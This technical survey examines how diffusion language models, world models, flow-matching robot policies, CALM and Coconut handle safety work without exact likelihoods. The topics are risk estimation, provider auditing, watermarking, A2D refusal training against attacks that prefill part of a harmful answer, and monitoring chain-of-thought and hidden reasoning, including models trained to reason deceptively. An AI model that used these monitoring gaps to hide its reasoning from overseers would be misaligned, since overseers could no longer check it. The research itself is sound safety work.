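Here p is the target model, q is the steered model, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the steered model gives harmful answers half the time and their average weight is 0.0002, the estimated risk is 0.0001. The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

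All the models in these tests were autoregressive. With ELBOs, each weight would be wrong by a factor of exp(G_q − G_p), where G_p is the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO under the target model, and G_q is the same gap under the other model. If the target model's gap is 3 nats larger, the estimated risk is about 20 times too low. This could well happen if reinforcement learning has taught the target model to avoid harmful answers, since Jiang and colleagues found that lowering the ELBO of bad answers widens the gap for those answers. But their evidence comes from a tiny model and does not concern safety training.

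Trajectory likelihoods would in principle remove this error. The risk is the total probability of all denoising runs that end in a harmful answer, so weighting each run by p(σ | x)/q(σ | x) gives an unbiased estimate, provided that the steered sampler can produce every harmful run that the target sampler can. Two samplers that each follow their own confidence ranking would often choose different positions and violate this condition. A tester could instead let the target model choose the positions and take only the tokens from the steered model, as long as the choice of positions depends only on the visible text. This would take an extra pass per step, and the weights could be much noisier than weights for finished answers, so the method may not achieve the savings that Angell and colleagues measured.

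Wu and Hilton study a different kind of rare event. They estimate how often random inputs make a chosen token the model's top prediction, in transformers with one to four layers and for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. With about 65,000 model calls per estimate, searching for inputs that trigger the token worked better than extrapolating from typical activations, and both worked better than plain sampling.

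The tester chooses the distribution that gives the input probabilities in this method, so they do not require a likelihood from the diffusion model. The method is still harder to apply to diffusion models, because Wu and Hilton's event depends on a single pass through the network, while a token in a diffusion model's answer can depend on many passes and random draws. The 2026 follow-up breaks a rare event into stages, so that six stages with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a million. Partly denoised texts might serve as such stages, but this is conjecture.

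### Scoring diffusion text autoregressively

DiffusionGemma's weights can still give exact likelihoods, but only for autoregressive generation. They still work in the original Gemma 4 architecture, which reads text from left to right and computes the exact likelihood of any text in one pass. This likelihood is not the probability that repeated denoising of whole blocks would produce the text.

The two modes behave measurably differently. In the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the autoregressive mode scores 84.2% on the mathematics competition AIME 2026 and the diffusion mode scores 69.1%, both with thinking switched on. Their GSM8K scores are almost the same, at 96.6% and 96.3%, but the two modes may still give different probabilities to the same answer.

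The difference matters most for errors caused by filling positions in parallel. A left-to-right model gives "New Angeles" a probability near zero, but a parallel sampler may produce it. DiffusionGemma's entropy limit makes such errors rarer, but a probability of one in a billion in autoregressive mode does not bound the probability in diffusion mode.

The sampler's settings change the distribution too. Google recommends at most 48 steps per block and a temperature that falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but anyone who runs the open weights can choose other values. A risk estimate made with the recommended settings does not cover those other values.

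Autoregressive scores may still be useful where the task only needs a good ranking. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) tests models that have both autoregressive and diffusion modes on six multiple-choice benchmarks. At eight billion parameters, ranking the candidate answers by autoregressive likelihood gave an average score of 74.8%, about two points higher than ranking them by the diffusion bound. Similarly, a text filter can use any model that recognises unusual text.

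### Checking which model a provider ran

A customer who pays for one model might receive a cheaper or altered one. If the claimed model is autoregressive, an auditor with its weights can compute the probability of each token in the returned text in one pass. Text from another model tends to contain more tokens with low probability under the claimed model. If the provider also discloses the random numbers it used in sampling, the auditor can recompute each token choice, apart from small differences due to rounding.

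An auditor cannot tell from a diffusion model's finished text which run produced it. To allow the same check, the provider would have to record the random numbers or the text after each step. The auditor could then repeat every step, allowing for small differences like those Lu and colleagues found when they replayed runs. An ELBO is a poor alternative, because differences in its gap from the exact log-likelihood could make an honest provider's text score worse than text from a substitute model.

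An auditor who sees only finished texts can send the same prompts to the provider and to a local copy of the model with the same sampler settings, then test whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. This needs no likelihoods, but detecting a small change takes many answers. The procedure follows from how the samplers work, but its accuracy for diffusion models is an open question.

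### Watermarks keyed to preceding tokens

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider adds to generated text so that a detector can recognise it later. In the common red-green scheme, the previous token and a secret key determine which part of the vocabulary is "green" for the next token. The sampler adds a constant δ to the logits of the green tokens, so they appear more often than usual. The detector recomputes the colours from the text and the key and counts the green tokens, so it needs neither the model nor a likelihood. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 275 tokens should contain about 69 green ones, and 100 would be very unlikely by chance.

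The watermark is hard to apply during generation because a masked diffusion model may fill a position while the token before it is still masked. The sampler then can't compute which tokens are green. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, first tried applying the watermark only where the previous token was already known. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, the detector recognised 63% of marked texts from LLaDA-8B and 49% from Dream-7B.

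Their own method uses the denoiser's predictions for the masked neighbours. If a candidate token would be green after "New" but red after "Los", and both are equally likely to come before it, the candidate gets half the usual boost. The method also favours tokens that are likely to make the following token green. The new probability at position i is proportional to

p(xᵢ) × exp(δ × [probability that xᵢ is green + probability that xᵢ makes the next token green])

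Both probabilities come from the pass that the sampler already runs. The detector is unchanged. With δ = 4, it recognised 99% of the marked texts from either model. At similar text quality, about 50 tokens gave it as much evidence as 350 tokens did with the simpler method.

The watermark lowered LLaDA's average accuracy over six benchmarks from 59.4% to 56.0%, but Dream's only from 50.4% to 50.1%. In texts of about 300 tokens, it withstood deletion or substitution of up to 30% of the words. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into Chinese and back weakened the watermark considerably, as it does with autoregressive watermarks, though longer texts partly make up for this.

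A simpler option is one fixed green list for the whole text, which works whatever order the tokens are generated in. Gloaguen and colleagues found that this watermark was harder to detect at the same text quality, and such watermarks are also easier to forge or remove. *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the field as only beginning. Gloaguen and colleagues tested masked diffusion, whereas DiffusionGemma's sampler could still change the previous token after applying the watermark to the next one, so the 99% figure may not carry over.

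### Refusal training and the first tokens

Safety training often teaches a model to begin its answer to a harmful request with a refusal. In an autoregressive model, the first few tokens largely determine the rest, and the training may hardly change the model's predictions for later tokens. A diffusion model can start anywhere in the answer, so it is unclear where such training takes effect.

In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared tuned and untuned LLaDA models. They took 150 harmful prompts with harmful answers from the untuned base model, revealed each answer token by token, and measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at every step. The divergence was high at the first steps and then fell quickly, whether they revealed the tokens from left to right, by confidence or at random. So the tuning's protection is concentrated in the first denoising steps, regardless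 of which parts of the text are revealed first. Attackers can exploit this by supplying part of a harmful answer for the model to complete.

Their remedy extends the refusal to every position. During training, they mask random parts of harmful answers and train the model to fill each blank with the token that normally marks the end of a text. On safe answers, the model learns to restore the original tokens as usual. Because the masking rate varies, the model is trained to refuse at every stage of an answer. This is ordinary denoising training with different targets, so it doesn't compare likelihoods.

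The table gives the average success rate of five kinds of attack. For comparison, Jeung and colleagues also trained each model with VRPO on safety preferences.

| Model | Before | VRPO | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 60.2% | 21.6% | 6.8% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 58.4% | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| Dream 7B Instruct | 40.2% | 22.7% | 2.8% |

A2D also lowered the success rates in nearly every test with five different filling orders, and the models' general abilities changed little. It caused no refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. On 70 longer prompts of the same kind, LLaDA's compliance rate fell from 55.7% to 47.1% after the training, while LLaDA 1.5's rose from 45.7% to 54.3%.

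The probability of the end token can also be used to detect harmful answers during generation, because it rises when an answer turns harmful. Jeung and colleagues stop generation if this probability exceeds a threshold at the leftmost blank in the first step. They use the leftmost blank because a short, harmless reply also has end tokens at later positions. At a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA 1.5 refused harmful requests six times faster and wrongly refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The method needs only one token probability, which a diffusion model can provide exactly.

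### Reading the reasoning before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A human or another model can read it for signs of deception or misuse. In an autoregressive model, the answer can depend on the reasoning, but the reasoning cannot depend on an answer the model has not yet written. In a diffusion model, the reasoning may depend on the answer even if it appears first on the page.

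In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer to come before the reasoning. By the fourth step, its top prediction was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning and corrected the answer to 8. In other cases, the model settled on an answer before completing the reasoning and could not easily change that answer. The reasoning that appears to support an answer may therefore be partly a result of it.

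This freedom exists only within a block of 256 tokens, so a long chain of thought is still generated mostly from left to right. But a short answer and its reasoning can fit in a single block.

Engels and colleagues also measured how much a monitor can learn from the finished text. In some tests, they changed the prompt in a way that affected the model's behaviour and checked whether a monitor could infer the effect from the response. In others, every solution had to use one of a few known steps, and the monitor had to find evidence of one. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally easy to monitor, even though DiffusionGemma's shorter chains of thought would, if anything, have made it harder to monitor.

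The responses in these tests spanned many blocks, which may partly explain the result. The tests also give no evidence about catching real misbehaviour. The only dataset available for that purpose was left out of the comparison because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it.

### What intermediate denoising states might add

The text after each denoising step can contain information that is missing from the final answer, including steps on which the answer depended. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. When it succeeded, the model often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following terms, and then replaced it with "Gold".

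The intermediate predictions also show the order in which the model builds an answer. When writing code, DiffusionGemma tended to fill in the main logic before the variables and comments above it. At one point in the square-number example, its predictions mixed two versions of the answer, one with a two-digit number and one with a single digit. The versions differed mainly in spacing, and Engels and colleagues did not find similar mixtures of answers with different meanings.

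These observations come from a handful of prompts, and how often such behaviour occurs is unknown. A monitor that reads every step might catch a plan that the model later overwrites, but the monitorability scores do not measure this benefit because they come from finished text. Such a monitor would have to interpret about 12 versions of each block and could still miss information in the vectors that DiffusionGemma passes between steps.

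## World models, robot policies and reasoning in hidden vectors

World models let an agent compare the likely results of several actions before it tries one. The main types differ in what they can compute about the probability of a particular future:

| Type of world model | How it predicts | What it can compute about a future | Tuning methods that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based | Writes the next state one token at a time | Exact likelihood of the tokens | DPO, PPO and GRPO, with an exact KL penalty |
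| Dreamer-style | Predicts a hidden state and decodes it into an observation | ELBO | Versions that use the ELBO, with errors from the gap |
| Video diffusion | Turns noise into frames over several steps | Score, and from it a bound or a slow likelihood estimate | Diffusion-DPO, DiffusionNFT, training on denoising runs |
| Joint-embedding | Predicts a vector that summarises the next observation | Distance between the predicted and the actual vector | More training on prediction error, but no method that needs a likelihood |

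The likelihood in the first row is exact for tokens but not for pixels, because a separate network loses some detail when it converts each video frame into tokens, and different token sequences may decode to nearly the same picture.

Many world models for visual data are sequential variational autoencoders, as Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *RLVR-World*. The Dreamer models of Danijar Hafner and colleagues are well-known examples. At every step, such a model predicts a hidden state, then infers it again from the actual observation. The ELBO adds up the following quantity over the steps:

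log p(observation | hidden state) − KL(inferred hidden state ‖ predicted hidden state)

If the model gave a door a 90% chance of being locked and the camera shows it open, the KL term is −log 0.1, or 2.3. A monitor could use a large value as a warning that the agent has met something unfamiliar. The ELBO can also be low because the inference network works poorly, so the warning is not always reliable.

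An agent can learn from a world model that has no tractable likelihood. If a policy π chooses the actions and a frozen world model p predicts the results, an imagined future has the probability

π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

Only the π terms depend on the policy's parameters, so the p terms drop out of the policy gradient. They also cancel in the importance ratio between two versions of the policy. Training the agent therefore requires only samples from the world model, not its likelihoods. The missing likelihood is a problem when developers want to tune the world model itself or compute the probability it assigns to a specific accident.

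### Reinforcement learning on token-based world models

Wu and colleagues treat the current state and the action as a question and the next state as the answer. They train with GRPO, using a reward that measures how closely the decoded prediction matches the actual next state. Because the model is autoregressive, the importance ratios and the KL penalty are as exact as in an ordinary language model.

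In one experiment with 31 text games, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had to predict the complete state of the game after an action. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly correct.

| Model | Action changes nothing | Action changes the state | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| With reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
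| With reinforcement learning, task-specific reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The small model nearly matches GPT-4 overall, but about 26 of the 30 points it gained come from cases where nothing happens. A planner depends more on the other cases, where the model is still wrong two times out of three.

Wu and colleagues trained a video model to predict the next seven camera frames of a robot arm. Before reinforcement learning, 48.6% of its predictions repeated earlier frames, probably because about a fifth of the tokens in each frame are the same as in the frame before. A few hundred updates of reinforcement learning cut this to 9.9% and lowered the perceptual error from 14.8 to 13.4. Continuing ordinary training for another 150,000 steps instead lowered the error only to 14.5.

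Rewarding accuracy can make a world model overconfident. Suppose a ball will roll left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. A model that predicts each direction at its true rate is right 52% of the time, while one that always predicts left is right 60% of the time. If the reference model has the true probabilities and the KL penalty has weight β = 0.1, the model that maximizes reward minus the penalty predicts left 92% of the time. Its likelihoods can still be computed exactly, but they no longer match the ball's true probabilities, so a planner using them would put the chance of the ball rolling right at 8% instead of 40%.

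The video results are consistent with such a loss of variety. A single prediction from the tuned model was better than the best of five from the original, but when each model made 100 predictions, the original's best was better. Wu and colleagues did not test how well the tuned models' probabilities match real frequencies. They also leave open whether the gains extend to actions unlike those in the training data, which a planner is likely to try when it searches widely.

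### Aligning the world model and aligning the agent

A world model should predict bad outcomes as accurately as good ones. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of breaking a glass, and developers tune the world model on people's preferences between outcomes. With a reward of −1 for a broken glass, 0 otherwise, and β = 0.5, the best tuned model gives the accident a probability of 1.5%. Tuning on the preference for intact glasses has made the model underestimate how often they break, so a planner that relies on it will take more risks. Preferences between outcomes therefore belong in the part of the agent that chooses actions.

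Wu and colleagues' web agent uses three separate models. A policy model proposes several actions, a world model predicts how each would change the web page, and a value model scores the predicted pages against the user's goal. Reinforcement learning raised the world model's F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false predictions, from 49.9% to 65.1%, but the agent's success rate rose only from 12.1% to 14.3%. The policy and value models stayed the same, so the experiment shows that better predictions help this agent complete tasks, but not that they make its goals safer.

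Developers can also use a world model to test a policy before it controls a real robot. Wu and colleagues ran four robot policies inside their video model on six tasks with drawers. The simulated success rates matched the real ones more closely than a hand-built simulator's did, and training the world model with reinforcement learning brought them closer still. This kind of oversight needs samples but no likelihoods. In this study, people had to judge the simulated videos because an automatic judge was unreliable.

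### Joint-embedding models

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) uses an encoder to turn an observation into a vector, called a representation, and a second network to predict the representation of a hidden or future part of the scene. It does not try to predict every pixel, so the representation can leave out details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from generative to predictive learning, since the model learns which aspects of the future are relevant and predictable.

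*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies this idea to video. According to the survey, the model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and reached 77.3% accuracy on a motion-recognition test. With another 62 hours of robot video, it learned to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements and could then pick up and move objects in new environments without training on the specific task. The planner gets an image of each subgoal and searches for actions whose predicted outcome has a representation close to the image's.

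This distance resembles an energy, but it does not define a probability for the next image. Two different images can have the same representation, and the model does not specify how to divide probability between them. The scale is also arbitrary, since doubling every vector the encoder produces would double all distances without making the predictions worse. DPO and importance ratios require probabilities, so developers can use them only by adding a component that defines a distribution, such as random noise of a known size around the predicted vector. That would give probabilities for representations but still not for observations.

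Best-of-N planning needs no such addition. If a policy independently proposes N actions and the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, the usual best-of-N bound limits the KL divergence from the policy, whatever kind of world model predicts the costs. A planner that searches all possible actions doesn't have this limit.

The main difficulty for oversight is that people cannot look at a predicted representation as they can a predicted video frame. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect whether the representation encodes a particular property, such as a hand being near the gripper. *V-JEPA 2* uses probes to measure how well the model understands videos, and also connects the encoder to a language model that answers questions about them. Tools that work well on real videos may not work on the model's predictions of the future.

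### LeCun's proposal: planning under built-in costs

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a complete agent around such a model in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The agent estimates the current state, uses the model to predict the results of a sequence of actions, and adjusts the actions to minimize the total predicted cost. It carries out the first action or the first few, observes the result, and plans again.

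The first part of the cost is the intrinsic cost, which designers write by hand and training can't change. The second is the critic, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic costs so that the agent can take into account consequences beyond its planning horizon. Safety requirements belong in the intrinsic cost. Suppose a robot can carry a cup along a short route in 5 seconds or a long one in 9, each second adds 1 to the cost, and passing close to a person adds 20. If someone is standing on the short route, its cost is 25, so the robot takes the long one, which has a cost of 9.

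The planner only compares costs, so it needs neither a likelihood nor a partition function. The agent's objective is explicit, so designers can read and test it, whereas safety training changes a language model's weights in ways that are hard to trace.

But a good plan depends on accurate predictions. If the world model fails to predict that a person will step onto the short route, the predicted cost is 5 and the safety term has no effect. Searching through many plans makes such errors more harmful because the planner favours plans whose costs the model underestimates. If 1,000 plans all have a true cost of 10 and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest predicted cost will be about 6.8.

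Even with a perfect world model, the cost function could still fail. A rule against moving near a person depends on a detector that recognises people, and the lowest-cost plan may be one that moves the person out of the camera's view. *V-JEPA 2* notes that the robot planner's capabilities depend on what its representation captures. Safety costs do too, because a cost computed from the representation cannot penalise a danger that the representation leaves out. The critic is a trained network, so it can also make errors even if the intrinsic cost is held fixed.

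These objections have partial answers. Planning again after every action corrects many prediction errors before they accumulate, although it comes too late for an action that can't be undone. LeCun also gives the predictor an extra variable that can represent different possible futures, so a planner could check a plan against several of them. Designers could add a cost term for uncertainty, measured by how much several world models disagree, or limit the search to actions that a policy trained on human behaviour would propose. None of these measures helps if the cost function measures the wrong thing. *V-JEPA 2* demonstrates planning towards visual goals, but not under built-in safety costs, so its results don't show whether such costs would reliably constrain a strong planner.

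### Robot policies based on flow matching

Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. A language model with 4 billion parameters writes the next subtask as text, such as "pick up the coffee cup". A smaller network with 860 million parameters then uses flow matching to turn random noise into a short series of joint positions, at 50 per second.

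The text has an exact likelihood, and a monitor can read it. The movements have no tractable likelihood, and Amin and colleagues say this makes policy gradient methods hard to apply to such models. Their training data also include demonstrations and corrections by human operators, and nobody knows how likely a person was to make a given movement. An importance ratio for those movements would therefore be unavailable even if the robot's own likelihood were exact.

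Their method, RECAP, turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning with a label. It first trains a value network to predict how many steps remain until the robot completes the task, with a large penalty for failure. RECAP then adds the text "Advantage: positive" to a training example if the action's progress exceeds the expected progress by more than a set threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Corrections by human operators always count as positive. The policy learns to imitate all the data, given the labels. When the robot is in use, the policy receives the positive label.

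Suppose a robot in the training data grasps a shirt by the collar 20% of the time and by the sleeve 80% of the time, and that 90% of collar grasps and 15% of sleeve grasps get a positive label. Positive examples make up 18% + 12% = 30% of the data, and 60% of them are collar grasps. A policy that has learned the labelled data perfectly will therefore grasp the collar 60% of the time when given the positive label, compared with 20% in the data as a whole.

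By Bayes' rule, the label changes the probability of an action by the factor

π(a | positive, o) / π(a | o) = p(positive | a, o) / p(positive | o)

where o is what the robot observes. The numerator is at most 1, so the factor never exceeds 1/p(positive | o), which is 3.3 in this example. The KL divergence from the policy that produced the data is therefore at most ln 3.3, or 1.2 nats per decision. Like the bound for best-of-N, this one needs no likelihood, but it assumes that the network reproduces the labelled data exactly. It also applies to a single round of training. Each new round adds data from the improved policy, so the distance from the original can grow.

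Squaring the factor would raise the share of collar grasps to 90%. Amin and colleagues mostly avoid strengthening the factor in this way because it can push the robot towards extreme, aggressive movements. Instead, they adjust the threshold for a positive label.

They tested the method on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. Training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and for the harder laundry task, and roughly halved the failures, compared with a version that had learned only from earlier data and demonstrations. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the harder laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. In a separate test, the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which it had often got wrong before. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time.

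On simple laundry, RECAP also did much better than a variant of PPO that replaced the likelihood with a one-step denoising loss, much as flow policy optimization does. This variant was stable only with very small updates, and it then hardly improved on the starting policy. All methods used the same stored data, which included old attempts and human actions. The comparison shows that PPO works poorly on this kind of data, but it might still work with new data after each update, since it is designed for fresh samples from the current policy. *Diffusion Policy Optimization without Drifting Apart* reports that its method of keeping the ELBO tight also stabilises diffusion policies for simulated control tasks, where fresh samples are easy to collect.

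Amin and colleagues mention another approach that leaves the large model frozen and trains a small policy to choose its starting noise. If that policy draws the noise from a normal distribution, its probabilities are easy to compute and ordinary policy gradients apply. When the same frozen, deterministic network turns noise into movements, the KL divergence between two distributions of movements can't exceed the divergence between the two distributions of noise. For example, shifting the mean of one coordinate of standard normal noise by 1 produces a KL divergence of at most 0.5 nats between the old and new distributions of movements.

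RECAP's reward covers only success and speed, so rough handling that saves time earns a positive label unless a human rater marks the attempt as a failure. In the two recorded attempts that Amin and colleagues show, the value network's prediction drops when the robot makes a mistake. A monitor could use that drop to stop the robot without knowing the probability of any movement. They used the network for training and did not test it as an alarm.

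### CALM: text without a likelihood

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) applies a similar kind of generator to text. Its model, CALM, predicts one vector for every four tokens. An autoencoder, trained beforehand, compresses the four tokens into the vector and recovers them with more than 99.9% accuracy. At each step, a transformer reads the text so far, and a small network called the generative head combines the transformer's output with random noise to produce the next vector in a single pass. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) also predicts vectors, but keeps refining the most recent few before converting them to tokens.

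Many noise values can lead to the same four tokens, and CALM has no formula for their total probability. It therefore trains on samples. With y as the correct vector and x, x′ and x″ as independent samples from the model, the loss is

2 × average of ‖x − y‖ − average of ‖x′ − x″‖

The first term pulls samples towards the correct vector, and the second rewards variety. Suppose the correct value is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. A model that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 1. A model that outputs 0 and 1 equally often has the same average distance to the correct value, but its samples differ from each other by 0.5 on average, so its loss is 0.5. Only the true distribution reaches the lowest possible loss. This quantity is called the energy score, although it does not assign an energy to each text as an energy-based model does.

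Shao and colleagues also had to replace perplexity. They use the Brier score, which for a model distribution P and a correct outcome y is 2P(y) − Σ P(x)². Two samples are enough for an unbiased estimate:

(1 if x₁ = y) + (1 if x₂ = y) − (1 if x₁ = x₂)

For the rolling ball, a model that predicts the true probabilities scores 0.52 on average, while one that always predicts left scores 0.2. Using this score as a world model's reward would therefore not reward overconfidence. The final measure, BrierLM, combines the scores for sequences of one to four tokens. Across ordinary language models of different sizes and stages of training, it had a correlation of −0.966 with the standard likelihood-based loss.

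BrierLM can compare models over a large collection of text, but it can't score a single long answer. Two samples from the model would almost never match the answer or each other, so the estimate would be zero for nearly every answer. It therefore can't replace a perplexity filter or the log-likelihoods in DPO.

Lowering the temperature is also harder, since CALM has no probabilities to adjust. At a temperature of 0.5, samples should follow a distribution proportional to P². The exact method draws two samples, keeps the result if they match, and otherwise starts again. If P is 0.6 for one group of tokens and 0.4 for another, this method produces the first group 69% of the time and takes 3.8 draws on average. With thousands of plausible options, matches become rare. A faster version draws a large batch and looks for repeats within it, but it only approaches the right distribution as the batch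 grows. Matching an ordinary model at a temperature of 0.5 took batches of about 200 samples.

With 371 million parameters, CALM scored 5.72 on BrierLM, slightly below the 6.05 of an ordinary transformer with 281 million. But it used 44% less compute for training and 34% less for generating text. Shao and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning and distillation would need new forms, because both normally rely on probabilities CALM can't compute. Best-of-N works unchanged, and its KL guarantee still holds. Training a small policy to choose the noise, as in robotics, might work too. Reinforcement learning on CALM appears to be untested.

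A monitor can still read everything CALM writes, including any reasoning. The model decodes each vector into tokens, which the transformer takes as input for the next step. When Shao and colleagues fed the vectors back in directly instead, the BrierLM score of a smaller test model fell from 4.70 to 3.25.

### Coconut: reasoning without text

Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, uses the network's final hidden vector at one step as the input for the next, without choosing a token (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*). After a fixed number of such steps, the model goes back to writing text. It first trains on written solutions, and each later stage of training replaces one more written step with hidden vectors, until only the answer remains as text.

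Coconut's hidden steps have no token probabilities, so a line of reasoning has no likelihood. The answer still has an exact likelihood because the hidden steps contain no randomness. A prompt always leads to the same vectors, and the answer's likelihood is the product of its token probabilities given the prompt and those vectors. DPO on pairs of final answers would therefore have an exact loss. The total probability of an answer is harder to compute for a model that writes out its reasoning, because it is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could precede the answer.

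GPT-2, a small older model, solved 34.1% of the GSM8K problems with Coconut, 42.9% with written reasoning and 16.5% with neither. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require planning, it scored 97.0% with Coconut and 77.5% with written reasoning. A version trained in the same stages but without hidden vectors scored 95.5%, so most of the advantage on these puzzles came from the training schedule.

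Hao and colleagues also interrupted the hidden reasoning and made the model continue in words. In one puzzle, after the first hidden step, the model gave its top option a probability of 0.33. One step later, it gave 0.87 to a path that began with a different option. This suggests that a single vector can hold several possible next steps, which makes the vector harder to translate into one sentence.

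### Reinforcement learning on hidden reasoning

GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, but Coconut's hidden reasoning is identical every time. At a low temperature the short answers are identical too, so they get equal rewards and every advantage is zero. *Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) adds variety with dropout, which switches off random units in the network. Each attempt gets its own pattern of inactive units and keeps it for all hidden steps. The program stores the random seed so it can recreate each attempt's reasoning exactly when it computes the update.

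The dropout pattern plays the same role as the order in which a diffusion model fills in tokens. Its probability doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so it cancels in the importance ratio and leaves the exact likelihood of the answer given that pattern. Jung proves that the first update on each batch follows, on average and up to a constant factor, the true gradient of the expected reward for a model that keeps using random dropout. Switching dropout off after training gives a slightly different model, which is another case of training-inference mismatch.

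The method raised Coconut's GSM8K score from 27.3% to 29.0%, or about 23 more correct answers out of 1,319, which is not much more than the statistical error. The result shows that GRPO can run on such a model, but is weak evidence that this training is worthwhile.

Other models build each hidden step as a mixture of the most probable tokens. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) describes how earlier methods add random noise to these mixtures and estimate their probability density, which PPO-style training needs. Its own method ranks correct attempts by an approximate log-probability, so errors in the density can affect the update in a way they cannot in Jung's method.

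### Monitoring hidden reasoning

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether hidden reasoning is harder to monitor. They added a hint to each question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is 1020, and counted the model as relying on the hint if its answer changed to match. A monitor had to detect this reliance using only the run with the hint. They tested models with about a billion parameters, some with written and some with hidden reasoning, on mathematics and common-sense questions.

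A probe on the network's activations while it wrote the answer was the most consistent monitor, whether the model reasoned in text or in hidden vectors. On mathematics, monitors that read the written reasoning could do as well, because the steps often led to a different answer from the one the model gave. Such a mismatch rarely shows on common-sense questions, because many explanations fit the same answer. Translating the hidden vectors into text and training a monitor on the result closed the gap for mathematics but not for common-sense questions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the access to the network's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or hidden.

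That conclusion comes from an artificial setting. The models with hidden reasoning exploited the hints in mathematics only after Ferreira and colleagues trained them to. The written reasoning was just a line of short calculations, much less than a large model would normally write. The probes also needed labelled examples of the behaviour, whereas anyone reading written reasoning can look for problems that nobody has thought to label. On common-sense questions, monitoring became less accurate when the questions came from a different dataset.

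*Ulterior Motives* (2026) examines a case in which labels are harder to get. It trained Coconut-style models whose hidden reasoning was misaligned although more than 91% of their outputs were moral. Linear probes trained on cases where the misalignment showed in the output also detected it where the output looked the same as an aligned model's. The signal was strongest in the first hidden steps, so a monitor that reads only the activations near the answer could miss part of it. The experiments cover social reasoning in Coconut-style models. The paper cautions that agents planning over many steps may behave differently, as may other designs such as CODI, which learns its hidden steps by matching the internal states of a model that reasons in words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has reproduced both designs on a 4-billion-parameter model, still far smaller than the models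 whose reasoning developers most need to monitor.
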